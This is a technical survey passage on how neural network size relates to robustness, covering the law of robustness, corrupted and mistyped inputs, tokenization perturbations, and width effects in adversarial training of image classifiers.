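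Shmalo's proof relies on how a ReLU neuron bends the function. The slope changes abruptly across a flat boundary in the input space, and bends along different boundaries cannot cancel everywhere. If the Lipschitz constant is $L$, slopes lie between $-L$ and $L$, so no bend can change the slope by more than $2L$. Very large weights therefore either make the function steep or cancel so completely that one can rewrite the network without them. Shmalo can then count different functions instead of possible weights. This doesn't work with a third layer, as Bubeck and Sellke's construction shows.

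The label noise assumption matters because clean labels may follow a simple rule. If the label were just the brightness of one pixel, a smooth function with very few parameters would fit any amount of data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3.3% of labels of +1 or −1 are flipped, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.13. For a network that fits every label, the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$ is then 0.36. Cleaner labels make this factor smaller, which reduces the limit.

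The law does not apply to a model that never fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one could stop training once the error reaches the noise level, and that earlier experiments on adversarial training had found early stopping useful. For the same reason, the law may not apply to many language models. The largest Pythia model has only one parameter for every 25 tokens of its training text, so it can hardly have memorized most of the chance variation in that text. Von Berg and colleagues, however, describe such language models as large enough to reach almost zero training loss.

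### Speculative readings of MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the adversarially trained digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they called "highly speculative". The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters, and reached roughly 95% at about 3 million. A network can get roughly 10% by giving every image the same label.

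To apply the law, they had to choose a dimension. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could, and published estimates put their effective dimension slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allowed for anything from 15 to 150:

$$60{,}000 \times 15 = 900{,}000 \qquad\qquad 60{,}000 \times 150 = 9{,}000{,}000$$

The law then predicts that a robust classifier needs about $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. The observed range was $2 \times 10^5$ to $3 \times 10^6$. The traditional rule of one parameter per example gives about $10^4$ to $10^5$, so the law's prediction is closer to the observed range.

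They list several reasons for caution. The noise level of the digits is unknown, and they simply equate it with the share of images that good ordinary models get wrong, which is a few percent. The experiments measured accuracy on new images under attacks that limit how much each pixel can change, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

The comparison also assumes that the law's unknown constant is 1. In the version of the theorem for finite classes, the proven exponent is $nd/L^2$ divided by at least 10,000. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an effective dimension of 150, the proven minimum for the digits is below 1,000 parameters. Mathematicians seldom look for the best constant in such proofs, so the real threshold may be much closer to $nd$. But the agreement with experiment is at most evidence that the formula has the right form.

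ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke suppose that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of values per image, and estimate that fitting the data smoothly takes $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The networks that researchers had trained to be robust on ImageNet had $10^8$ to $10^9$. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet simply because networks were too small.

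The ImageNet estimate is less certain than the one for digits. The paper cites a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would give only 560 million parameters, no more than existing networks had. It justifies a higher figure on the grounds that data packed into a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions. For example, a sphere with a tenth of the radius counts as having a hundred times the dimension. But nobody has measured this effect for photographs. The number of images is also uncertain, because 14 million is the size of the full collection and the usual thousand-class version has about 1.3 million. Using the smaller number would lower the estimate tenfold.

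Wu and colleagues interpret the results on these datasets differently. They write that a model with $10^6$ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10 and that $10^7$ to $10^8$ are enough for ImageNet, which they take as support for a law that requires about $n$ parameters instead of $nd$. The same results can seem to support both laws because neither interpretation specifies how robust a model has to be. Only measurements on larger ImageNet models can test the prediction.

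### Smoothness without copies

The parameters that the law requires need not be redundant. In the construction with bumps, which can be as smooth as the law allows, each bump stores the position and label of one training example. If one bump is deleted, the function no longer fits that example, because no other bump stores it.

Shmalo gives a neural network with the same property. If the training inputs lie on a sphere and are far enough apart, a two-layer ReLU network with $2n$ neurons can fit every label with a Lipschitz constant below 5. The network is smooth with respect to its input, but it uses two neurons for each example, and removing them would make its output for that example zero. The clones that Doimo and colleagues found let a network tolerate such losses, but nobody has shown that they make it smoother.

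In two-layer networks, exact copies of a neuron do not count towards the law's requirement. Another of Shmalo's theorems replaces the number of neurons with the number of different boundaries along which the function bends. A network of 1,000 neurons containing ten copies each of 100 neurons has only 100 boundaries, so it has the same lower limit as a network of 100 neurons. Near-copies with slightly different boundaries count separately.

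The law also holds for pruned networks. If all but $s$ of the weights are zero, $s$ replaces $p$, up to a logarithmic factor. Removing 90% of the weights therefore raises the lower limit on steepness about threefold, provided the pruned network still fits the noise. The network may not become any steeper, because the original may have been well above its own limit. The law also applies to a small network trained by distillation to imitate a large one, because it covers every function that the small network can represent.

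### Why size is not sufficient

The law sets only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so a large network's constant can be far above it. Peter describes results by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. In the first, the random features model, all layers except the last keep their random starting weights. These models stayed non-robust at every size, by the sensitivity measure Bombari and colleagues used. The second kind approximates networks whose weights barely change during training, and some of these became robust once they had about $nd$ parameters. So whether extra parameters make a network more robust depends on its architecture and on which of its weights are trained. The 2020 paper on two-layer networks had already listed the effect of the training algorithm as an open question.

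Shmalo also trained small two-layer networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, each with a random label. Training penalized a quantity that limits the Lipschitz constant, so it favored smooth solutions.

| Neurons | Measured Lipschitz constant | $\sqrt{n/m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 96 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 384 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

With sixteen times as many neurons, the limit fell by three quarters, but the measured constant fell by only 14%. Shmalo did not train the networks to the best possible solution, so smoother ones may exist, but developers also have to rely on the networks that training finds.

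### Data that no network can fit smoothly

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and allow any distribution of inputs of length at most 1. They prove a lower limit of order

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

This lower limit is smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Wu and colleagues conclude that about $n$ parameters "may also be enough" for a smooth fit, but a weaker lower limit does not show that such a fit exists, and the stronger limit still applies to Gaussian data. They also present their result as a proof of the two-layer conjecture under bounded weights. Their limit is weaker than the conjecture as Shmalo states it, because it has the number of parameters under the square root where the conjecture has the number of neurons, and each neuron has about $d$ parameters.

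Their other limit does not involve the number of parameters at all. Any function that fits noisy labels below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

$$\epsilon\, n^{1/d}$$

As more points fill the same $d$-dimensional space, some must come close together, at distances of about $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ points. Noise gives some close neighbors different labels, and a function that fits both has to be steep between them. Extra parameters cannot prevent this steepness, because they do not move the points apart.

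This limit matters mainly when the data has very few dimensions. For $n^{1/d}$ to reach 10, a dataset needs 1,000 points in 3 dimensions, $10^{15}$ in 15 dimensions and $10^{40}$ in 40. For MNIST, with an effective dimension of 15, $n^{1/d}$ is about 2. The proven limit also divides $n^{1/d}$ by several hundred.

Wu and colleagues suggest that when a dataset is too large for its dimension, removing some training data or adding extra input dimensions may improve robustness. Their numbers give little reason to do this with ordinary image collections. The paper also proves that, for some distributions, a smooth model needs a number of examples exponential in $d$ to predict new data well, so removing data could do harm.

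### From training data to robust classification

The original law limits how smoothly a model can fit its training data, while robust accuracy is measured on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, worst-case smoothness and robust performance on new data a "fantastic open problem".

Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. Because this is an average over the data distribution, it includes new inputs, and one steep place far from the data does not affect it. They consider classifiers whose training error is lower than the best error that any classifier in the class achieves on new data. Under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, class stability is at most of order

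$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

as long as the dimension is high. With about one parameter per example, the average distance is then only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and keeping it from shrinking as $d$ grows takes about $nd$ parameters. They prove this first for finite classes of classifiers. For infinite classes they prove a similar result about the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

A low average distance also limits robust accuracy. If the average is 0.02, at most 20% of inputs can have a distance of 0.1 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.02. So at most 20% of inputs can withstand every change shorter than 0.1. If the assumptions hold, a small network that fits noisy labels is therefore vulnerable on new inputs as well. A larger network isn't necessarily robust, because even with $nd$ parameters its average distance may be small.

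In von Berg and colleagues' experiments, class stability increased with network size. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 until the networks classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. They estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary by attacking it with larger and larger changes until the network's answer changed. On CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with width and then leveled off. The researchers expect such a plateau because even the best possible classifier has to place its boundary somewhere between the classes. But these networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the results are weak evidence of what good image classifiers would gain from more width.

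More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study how a smooth fit to noisy training data relates to error on new data under attack. Let $\rho$ be the length of change that the attacker may make and $\hat{R}$ the ordinary training error. The training error under attack is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{\hat{R}} + L\rho\right)^2$$

because each output moves by at most $L\rho$. On new data, the error can never fall below the noise level $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. For example, suppose that $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the training error is 0.04 and $L\rho = 0.1$. The error under attack is then at most 0.09 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data.

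A smooth model can look robust on its training examples because it has memorized their noise. More and colleagues cite work showing a similar gap in practice, where prolonged adversarial training can keep reducing the loss on attacked training inputs while the loss on attacked new inputs rises.

More and colleagues also derive lower limits on the Lipschitz constant. For the class of all smooth functions, the limit remains of order $n^{1/d}$, as in Wu and colleagues' result. For functions with a small error under attack, the limit depends on $\rho$. For a fixed $\rho$ it levels off as the dataset grows, so for very large datasets Wu and colleagues' limit, which covers the same functions, is stronger. Neither limit includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that it would enter only with further assumptions, such as isoperimetry, so their results do not show whether a larger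 network would be more robust on new data.

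## Random noise, corrupted inputs and unfamiliar data

If redundancy makes networks robust, larger models should at least withstand disturbances that nobody has optimized against them, such as blur, typing errors or an unfamiliar style of drawing. Even here, redundant copies of a feature help only if they react differently to the same input. For small changes, copies reduce the effects of random noise and of an attack by the same proportion, since both depend on the average of the copies' gradients. It would be strong evidence against the redundancy argument if larger models were no better on noisy inputs, but any improvement could have another cause.

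### Thirty-six image classifiers

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six kinds of disturbance:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the photograph
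- semi-transparent patterns of nested polygons
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions collected by Hendrycks and Dietterich
- paintings, sketches and embroideries in place of photographs

The paper calls these changes attacks, but the study did not search for changes that would fool a particular model. It tested every model on the same kinds of change, many far more visible than a change of 8/255 per pixel. The results therefore provide little evidence about adversarial examples, and Zimmerli and colleagues recommend repeating the study with gradient-based attacks.

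Induced error here means the share of a model's correctly classified images that it got wrong once they were disturbed. On average, it fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images. These figures come from separate fits, and the larger models also tended to have more training data. A joint fit gave drops of 12.5 points for size and only 0.5 points for data.

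The joint fit may understate the value of data. Two CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, had the same architecture and 428 million parameters each. The one trained on 400 million images had an induced error of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion similarly selected images had an induced error of 24.3%, a fall of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in training images.

The choice of images and the training method could matter more than model size or the number of training images. The largest DINOv2 model, which learned without labels from a curated collection of 142 million images, had the lowest induced error, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models of roughly the same size trained on about 155 times as many images and had induced errors of about 16% and 19%. PaliGemma, the largest model at 2.9 billion parameters, had an induced error of 32%, although the formula for size predicts 14%.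 PaliGemma was not designed for this task, and the experimenters trained only a final classification layer for it, which may explain part of the difference.

Models from the same family, trained on the same images, allow a cleaner comparison. The last column averages the published results for the six disturbances.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on clean images | Induced error |
|---|---|---|---|
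| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 80.9% | 33% |
| DINOv2-B | 87 million | 84.4% | 22% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 86.2% | 13% |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 million | 86.7% | 10% |
| BEiT-B | 86 million | 84.5% | 29% |
| BEiT-L | 307 million | 87.2% | 21% |
| ViT-B-32 | 88 million | 81.2% | 41% |
| ViT-L-32 | 307 million | 81.0% | 40% |

In the DINOv2 family, the induced error fell by about 13 points per tenfold increase in size, almost exactly the rate across all 36 models. The BEiT pair improved at a similar rate. The larger ViT model was hardly more robust than the smaller one, and no more accurate on clean images. One pair is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if size helps mainly when it lets a model learn the classes better. Factors other than size and clean accuracy also matter, since DINOv2-B and BEiT-B are equally large and about equally accurate, yet their induced errors differ by 7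 points.

Training on similar disturbances can improve accuracy as much as a large increase in size. When photographs from ten easily distinguished classes were covered by a dense polygon pattern, six people averaged 93% correct and an ordinary ResNet50 got 26%. After further training on photographs with a simpler, fainter pattern, the same 26-million-parameter network reached 87%, matching DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters. The retrained network also handled new shapes and rotations, but did less well with colors it had not seen in training.

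### Typing errors

Larger language models usually tolerate typing errors somewhat better. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares small, medium and large models in several families. At a typing-error rate of 10%, small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score and large ones lost 3.7%. Models of every size lost some accuracy.

Differences between models of the same size can be larger than this. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typing errors lowered its accuracy by almost nine times as many percentage points as they did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The ratio is approximate because the comparison used 500 requests and one random set of errors.

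Large models also fail under heavy noise. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved 94% of a set of school arithmetic problems when the text was clean. Its accuracy fell to 48%, 30%, 12% and then 1% as the number of typing errors increased.

### The same text in unusual tokens

Researchers can also change a language model's input without changing the text. A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and it always splits the same text in the same way. It might treat "cat" as one token, although "c" and "at" are also in its vocabulary. Feeding the model "c" and "at" instead gives it a sequence that almost never appeared in training. Because the text is the same, this avoids a common doubt about robustness tests on text, which is whether the change also altered the correct answer.

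Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models on 20 English benchmarks with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its average score, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. The models are all about the same size, and the more accurate ones were more robust.

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) extended the test to 27 languages and compared three sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were MLQA, a set of questions about passages, and MGSM, a set of arithmetic word problems. The loss is the percentage by which the normal score falls when the text is split at random.

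| Parameters | MLQA score | MLQA loss | MGSM score | MGSM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 47.6 | 14.65% | 44.3 | 21.09% |
| 8 billion | 58.1 | 12.00% | 45.9 | 19.95% |
| 14 billion | 65.3 | 10.84% | 45.3 | 16.21% |

MGSM is the more informative of the two benchmarks. The larger models were barely better at the original problems, but their scores fell less when the tokens changed, so greater skill at arithmetic does not explain the improvement in robustness. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that most of the benefit of size comes between 4 and 8 billion parameters. That fits the MLQA results, but on MGSM most of the improvement came above 8 billion.

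Two multiple-choice tests gave no usable result for the smallest model, which often failed to follow the instructions and scored more than a quarter higher when the text was split at random. The loss on these tests fell by only about 1.4 percentage points between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The choice of model family again mattered more than size. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% over six tasks and Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, a wider gap than between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models on either task in the table. Gemma-3-12B did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on this test, losing 9.9%, but worse when every character became a separate token (20.9% against 16.1%). Which of two models is more robust may therefore depend on the type of disturbance.

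### Forcing a model off its preferred wording

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, disturb the model's output rather than its input. Whenever a model is about to start a new word, they block its first choice and make it continue with its second. They then take the arithmetic problems the model normally solves and count how many it still solves. The rule is fixed in advance, so the substitutions aren't chosen to do the most harm.

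The Qwen2.5 models were tested both as base models, which have only learned to predict text, and after alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions:

| Parameters | Base model still solves | Aligned model still solves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 8% | 48% |
| 32 billion | 59% | 93% |
| 72 billion | 39% | 85% |

Larger models did much better overall, but not every increase in size helped. The base model with 3 billion parameters still solved 23%, more than the one with 7 billion, and the largest base model, with 72 billion, did 20 points worse than the one with 32 billion. Kamijo and colleagues used only 100 problems for most sizes, so the 8-point difference between the two largest aligned models could easily be chance. The 20-point difference between the base models is less likely to be. The 32-billion base model also did better when the models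 chose their words partly at random, keeping 53% of its accuracy while the 72-billion model kept 38%.

Rounding the weights may have contributed to the drop at 72 billion parameters. The experimenters ran the largest models with 4-bit weights but checked the effect of this only in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Rounding harms some models more than others, so it may account for some of the measured differences between them.

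Size made little or no difference on other tasks. In a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell towards chance at every size, because the blocked word was often the letter of the answer. Programming performance collapsed almost completely in every model tested, because a required keyword such as "return" has no synonym. On factual questions, accuracy fell gradually at all sizes. A model can recover only if another wording leads to the same answer, so robustness here depends partly on redundancy in the language.

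### Being right every time

Some of the strongest current models still fail on easy questions when the wording or a picture changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, many of them about pictures. A model passed a group only if it answered all four questions correctly in each of four tries, which required 16 correct answers in all. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of the groups on average.

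If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would pass only about 61% of the groups. The actual rate is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers would therefore remove few of its errors.

Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models tested made mistakes on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Copies inside one model are unlikely to correct errors that separate models from different companies share.

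The exam compares commercial models by product tier, and tiers can differ in training as well as size, so it does not isolate the effect of size. Higher tiers were usually more reliable, but the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon passed 85.8% of groups, while the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%. Reasoning for longer raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass rate from 35.3% to 67.6% with no change in its parameters. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. A model that passes 86% of these groups would probably be more consistent on ordinary easy questions.

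### Is redundancy the cause?

The experiments support the prediction that larger models usually withstand undirected disturbances better. They do not show that redundancy is the reason, because none measured how many copies of a feature a model held. A larger model may instead have learned more about sketches, misspellings or alternative ways to solve a problem.

Some of the largest gains came from further training, which adds no spare neurons. Alignment training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 8% to 48% in the test with blocked words. Zheng and colleagues found that base models produced nonsense when given oddly split text, and began to answer fluently as they were trained to follow instructions. They suggest that both kinds of model can interpret the text but process it as misspelled, so a base model continues in the same style while an instruction-trained model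 answers in its own. However, the study of multilingual typing errors found that such training raised scores without making models more robust.

The MGSM result is the best evidence here that size does more than improve ordinary performance. Copies could explain it, but the larger models may also have learned more about how words are spelled, which would help them recognize a word from unusual pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their study does not separate the possible causes.

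Doimo and colleagues silenced most of a wide layer to find clones. Repeating this with blurred or noisy images would test more directly whether the extra clones protect against corruption. If they do, accuracy on those images should fall as the clones are removed, even while accuracy on clean images holds steady.

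## Width and depth in image classifiers under attack

Larger image classifiers usually withstand blur and noise better, but studies of deliberate attacks have reached opposite conclusions about whether size helps. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers trained and attacked the networks and which images they counted.

### Ordinary training

The simplest comparison is to train networks of different widths on clean images only and then attack them. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with fully connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits and with ResNets on CIFAR-10. They trained each type at ten widths, with the same depth and training recipe, and attacked 1,000 test images using PGD at a range of budgets. The widest networks made clearly fewer errors than the narrow ones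 under the same attack. Extra width kept helping even after it stopped improving accuracy on clean images, so better clean accuracy does not explain the whole effect.

The wide networks were only relatively robust. Networks trained without attacked images are usually still easy to fool, as Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers were.

Gupta, Chen and colleagues also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant from the steepest slope they could find near the test images. Lower estimates correlated with higher robust accuracy in the fully connected networks and the ResNets. This fits the law of robustness, although sampling can miss the steepest slopes.

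Width can also change how long a network trains. Von Berg and colleagues found that in digit classifiers with eight hidden layers, the average distance to the nearest input with a different answer at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach the required training accuracy, while the widest needed only two. When every network trained for the same time, the distance grew with width across the whole range.

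### Attacks that fail without warning

Gupta, Chen and colleagues suspected that failed attacks had caused some of the contradictions in earlier work. When an attack fails, the program gives no warning. It returns an image that the network still classifies correctly, and the researcher counts that image as robust. If attacks fail more often on large networks, those networks will seem more robust when their size has only made adversarial images harder to find.

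To check for this, they repeated the tests with AutoAttack and ran Indicators of Attack Failure, a set of six automatic checks for known faults in gradient-based attacks. Wide networks had the same advantage under AutoAttack, and none of the six checks found a fault.

Failed attacks therefore probably don't explain the advantage in these experiments. They may not explain the earlier disagreement either, because many of the studies that found size harmful tested something different. Some analyzed linear models, some studied networks that rely on misleading clues such as the background, and some used adversarial training. Size can help after one kind of training and harm after another, even when no attack fails.

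### Larger changes in places people ignore

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured the smallest change that fools each network, rather than fixing a budget. It tested 283 ImageNet classifiers from about a decade of research, using 1,000 images from different classes. More accurate networks generally took larger changes to fool, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size of the change. The most accurate network, at 89.6%, withstood changes about as large as adversarially trained ResNets did.

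They measured changes by Euclidean length, which depends on the size of the image. The most accurate network takes images 336 pixels wide, and the same change to every pixel is 1.5 times as long in an image that size as in one 224 pixels wide. But the correlation was just as strong, 0.72, when they limited the change per pixel instead, so image size cannot be the main reason for the correlation.

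A more serious concern is that each search took only three steps of PGD, so it probably missed many smaller changes, and may have missed more of them in some networks than in others. A very small trial with a stronger attack gave a similar pattern. Linsley and colleagues attribute the trend to scale, but they correlated robustness with accuracy, not parameter count, and networks also improved over the decade through new architectures and more data.

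The researchers then compared the attacks with maps in which volunteers had marked the parts of each picture that mattered for recognizing it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. In a network with 79.0% accuracy, the attacks tended to alter the marked parts (a correlation of 0.38). In the most accurate network, the correlation was −0.15, so the attacks tended to alter parts that the volunteers had not marked. Across all the networks, the correlation fell as accuracy rose.

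A large change to a monkey's face may confuse a person too, but a change of the same size in the background leaves the monkey easy to recognize. Better networks force the attacker to make larger changes, but people may find those changes easier to ignore.

*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, reports the same two trends. It finds that adversarial training improves both measures, as does harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the parts of the image that people marked. Unlike adversarially trained networks, harmonized ones kept their accuracy on clean images, but they were less robust to attack. In the 2023 experiments, a harmonized ResNet50 withstood an average change of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one.

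*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that a model's similarity to human vision correlates only weakly, on average, with its robustness under AutoAttack, although a few measures of similarity predict robustness well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 can still draw class boundaries very differently from people.

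### Clean accuracy and stability

Mądry and colleagues gave early evidence that adversarial training needs large networks. They trained small digit classifiers that gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet and a version ten times as wide, and the wider one was more accurate on both clean and adversarial images. Later researchers also mostly reported their best results on wide networks.

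*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates the two conditions an image must meet to count towards robust accuracy. The network must classify the image correctly, and no allowed change to the image may alter the answer. Stability is the share of images that meet the second condition, whether the answer is right or wrong, so a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

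Training has to balance the two. If $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the clean image and $L_{\text{attacked}}$ the loss on the attacked one, the network minimizes the average of

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{attacked}} - L_{\text{clean}})$$

The regularization strength $\lambda$ sets how much weight stability gets. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES, a popular variant, replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of how far the attack moves the network's output. The original TRADES paper used $\lambda = 6$.

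Wu, Chen and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at three widths and six values of $\lambda$. The table shows the results at $\lambda = 6$ and at the best value for each width. The last column is the attack success rate, calculated from their results.

| Width | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 37.3% |
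| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 36.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 34.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 31.4% |

At $\lambda = 6$, wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable, and robust accuracy stopped improving after width 5. Wider networks did best with a larger $\lambda$. Tripling it to 18 raised the widest network's robust accuracy by 2.25 percentage points and put it ahead of the others. Because adversarial training takes a lot of compute, researchers had usually chosen $\lambda$ on small networks and then used the same value for large ones. Some comparisons may therefore have understated the benefit of width.

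Wu, Chen and colleagues recorded the ratio between the two parts of the loss in a small, well-tuned network and adjusted $\lambda$ automatically to keep the same ratio in a larger one. For the widest network, this gave the same robust accuracy as trying six values by hand, but took 50 hours of GPU time instead of 192. The benefit also held under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where the network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for a published TRADES network of the same size.

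The stability measure makes wide networks look worse than they are because it also counts wrong answers that stay the same under attack. At $\lambda = 6$, the narrowest network misclassified 24% of the clean images, and about nine in ten of these errors were stable. A network that makes fewer mistakes has fewer stable errors, so its stability can fall even if its correct answers are no easier to overturn. The attack success rate excludes these errors, and at $\lambda = 6$ it was slightly lower in the wide networks than in the narrowest one.

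With the method of Mądry and colleagues, wider networks did lose stability. At $\lambda = 1$, the attack success rate rose from 37.9% in the narrowest network to 41.5% in the widest. Robust accuracy still rose from 48.0% to 50.1%, because the gain in clean accuracy outweighed the loss of stability.

### Why a wider network might be steeper

Wu, Chen and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a theory of very wide networks. In these networks, each weight needs to change only slightly during training, because many small changes add up to a large change in the output. The weights stay so close to their random starting values that the output depends on them almost linearly. The neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how learning from one input changes the output for another, then determines the whole course of training. Researchers can therefore calculate properties of the trained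 network from its starting weights.

For a network with $m$ neurons per layer and $H$ layers, they prove that the slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order

$$\sqrt{mH}$$

Quadrupling the width doubles this limit. They also measured the slopes during adversarial training and found that they were generally larger in wider networks.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a network may be much smoother than that limit requires. The theorem therefore does not contradict the law of robustness, which sets a lower limit.

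Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derive a different upper limit for networks whose weights barely move. It concerns the average effect of small random changes, so it says little about an attacker. With one common choice of starting weights, a network with $L$ layers and $o$ outputs has an average sensitivity of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{o}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + 1$$

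apart from constant factors. The first term grows until $m = L^3/2$, which is 32 neurons per layer for four layers and 500 for ten, and then shrinks to almost nothing. Extra width should thus do harm at first, then help, and finally make no difference. In experiments on digits with 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer, sensitivity rose and then fell in this way.

The effect of depth depended on the starting weights. Deeper networks were more sensitive with He initialization but less sensitive with LeCun initialization, which uses smaller weights. With LeCun initialization, the limit on sensitivity fell by about 30% with each added layer. But the smaller weights shrink all the network's scores at the same rate before training, which does not make a classifier harder to fool.

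### Theories in which extra parameters do harm

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculate exactly how width affects adversarial training in a two-layer random features model, where only the last layer is trained. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The numbers of neurons, examples and input dimensions grow in fixed proportion to one another.

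Without an attacker, the error on new data was lowest at infinite width. With a strong attacker, the error first rose as the network got wider, then fell, but never below the error of a model that always outputs zero.

The strong attacks in this theory are unlike faint changes to a photograph. In one case, the attacker could shift the true rule's output by 1, which is as much as that output typically varies between inputs. With a noise variance of 0.5, even a model that matched the true rule exactly would have a mean squared error of about 2.6 under attack, compared with 1.5 for a model that always outputs zero.

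The results for weaker attacks are more relevant. With an attack a tenth as large and at least a hundred examples per input dimension, adding neurons increased the error across the whole range of widths. With three examples per dimension and no noise in the labels, the best network had more parameters than examples, and adding neurons beyond that point increased the error. The setting is unfavorable to large networks because the first layer cannot learn better features and the rule being learned is linear, so the extra capacity has little to learn except noise.

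The length of training may matter more than width. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study ordinary training of very wide networks on noisy data. If training stops at the right time, the error under attack falls as data is added, at the best rate any method can guarantee. The error under attack grows without limit if training continues until the network fits every noisy label exactly. The clones that Doimo and colleagues found formed only after networks had stopped making errors on their training data. When labels are noisy, the training that produces redundancy may therefore also make a network easier to attack.

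*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new inputs, if the classes are far enough apart relative to the size of the attack. The proof constructs such networks directly and does not show that training would produce them.

### Where a network's parameters are

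Two networks of the same size can differ in robustness. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, adversarially trained 125 versions of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, varying the depth of each of its three stages (groups of layers). Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy differed by about 6 points, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million.

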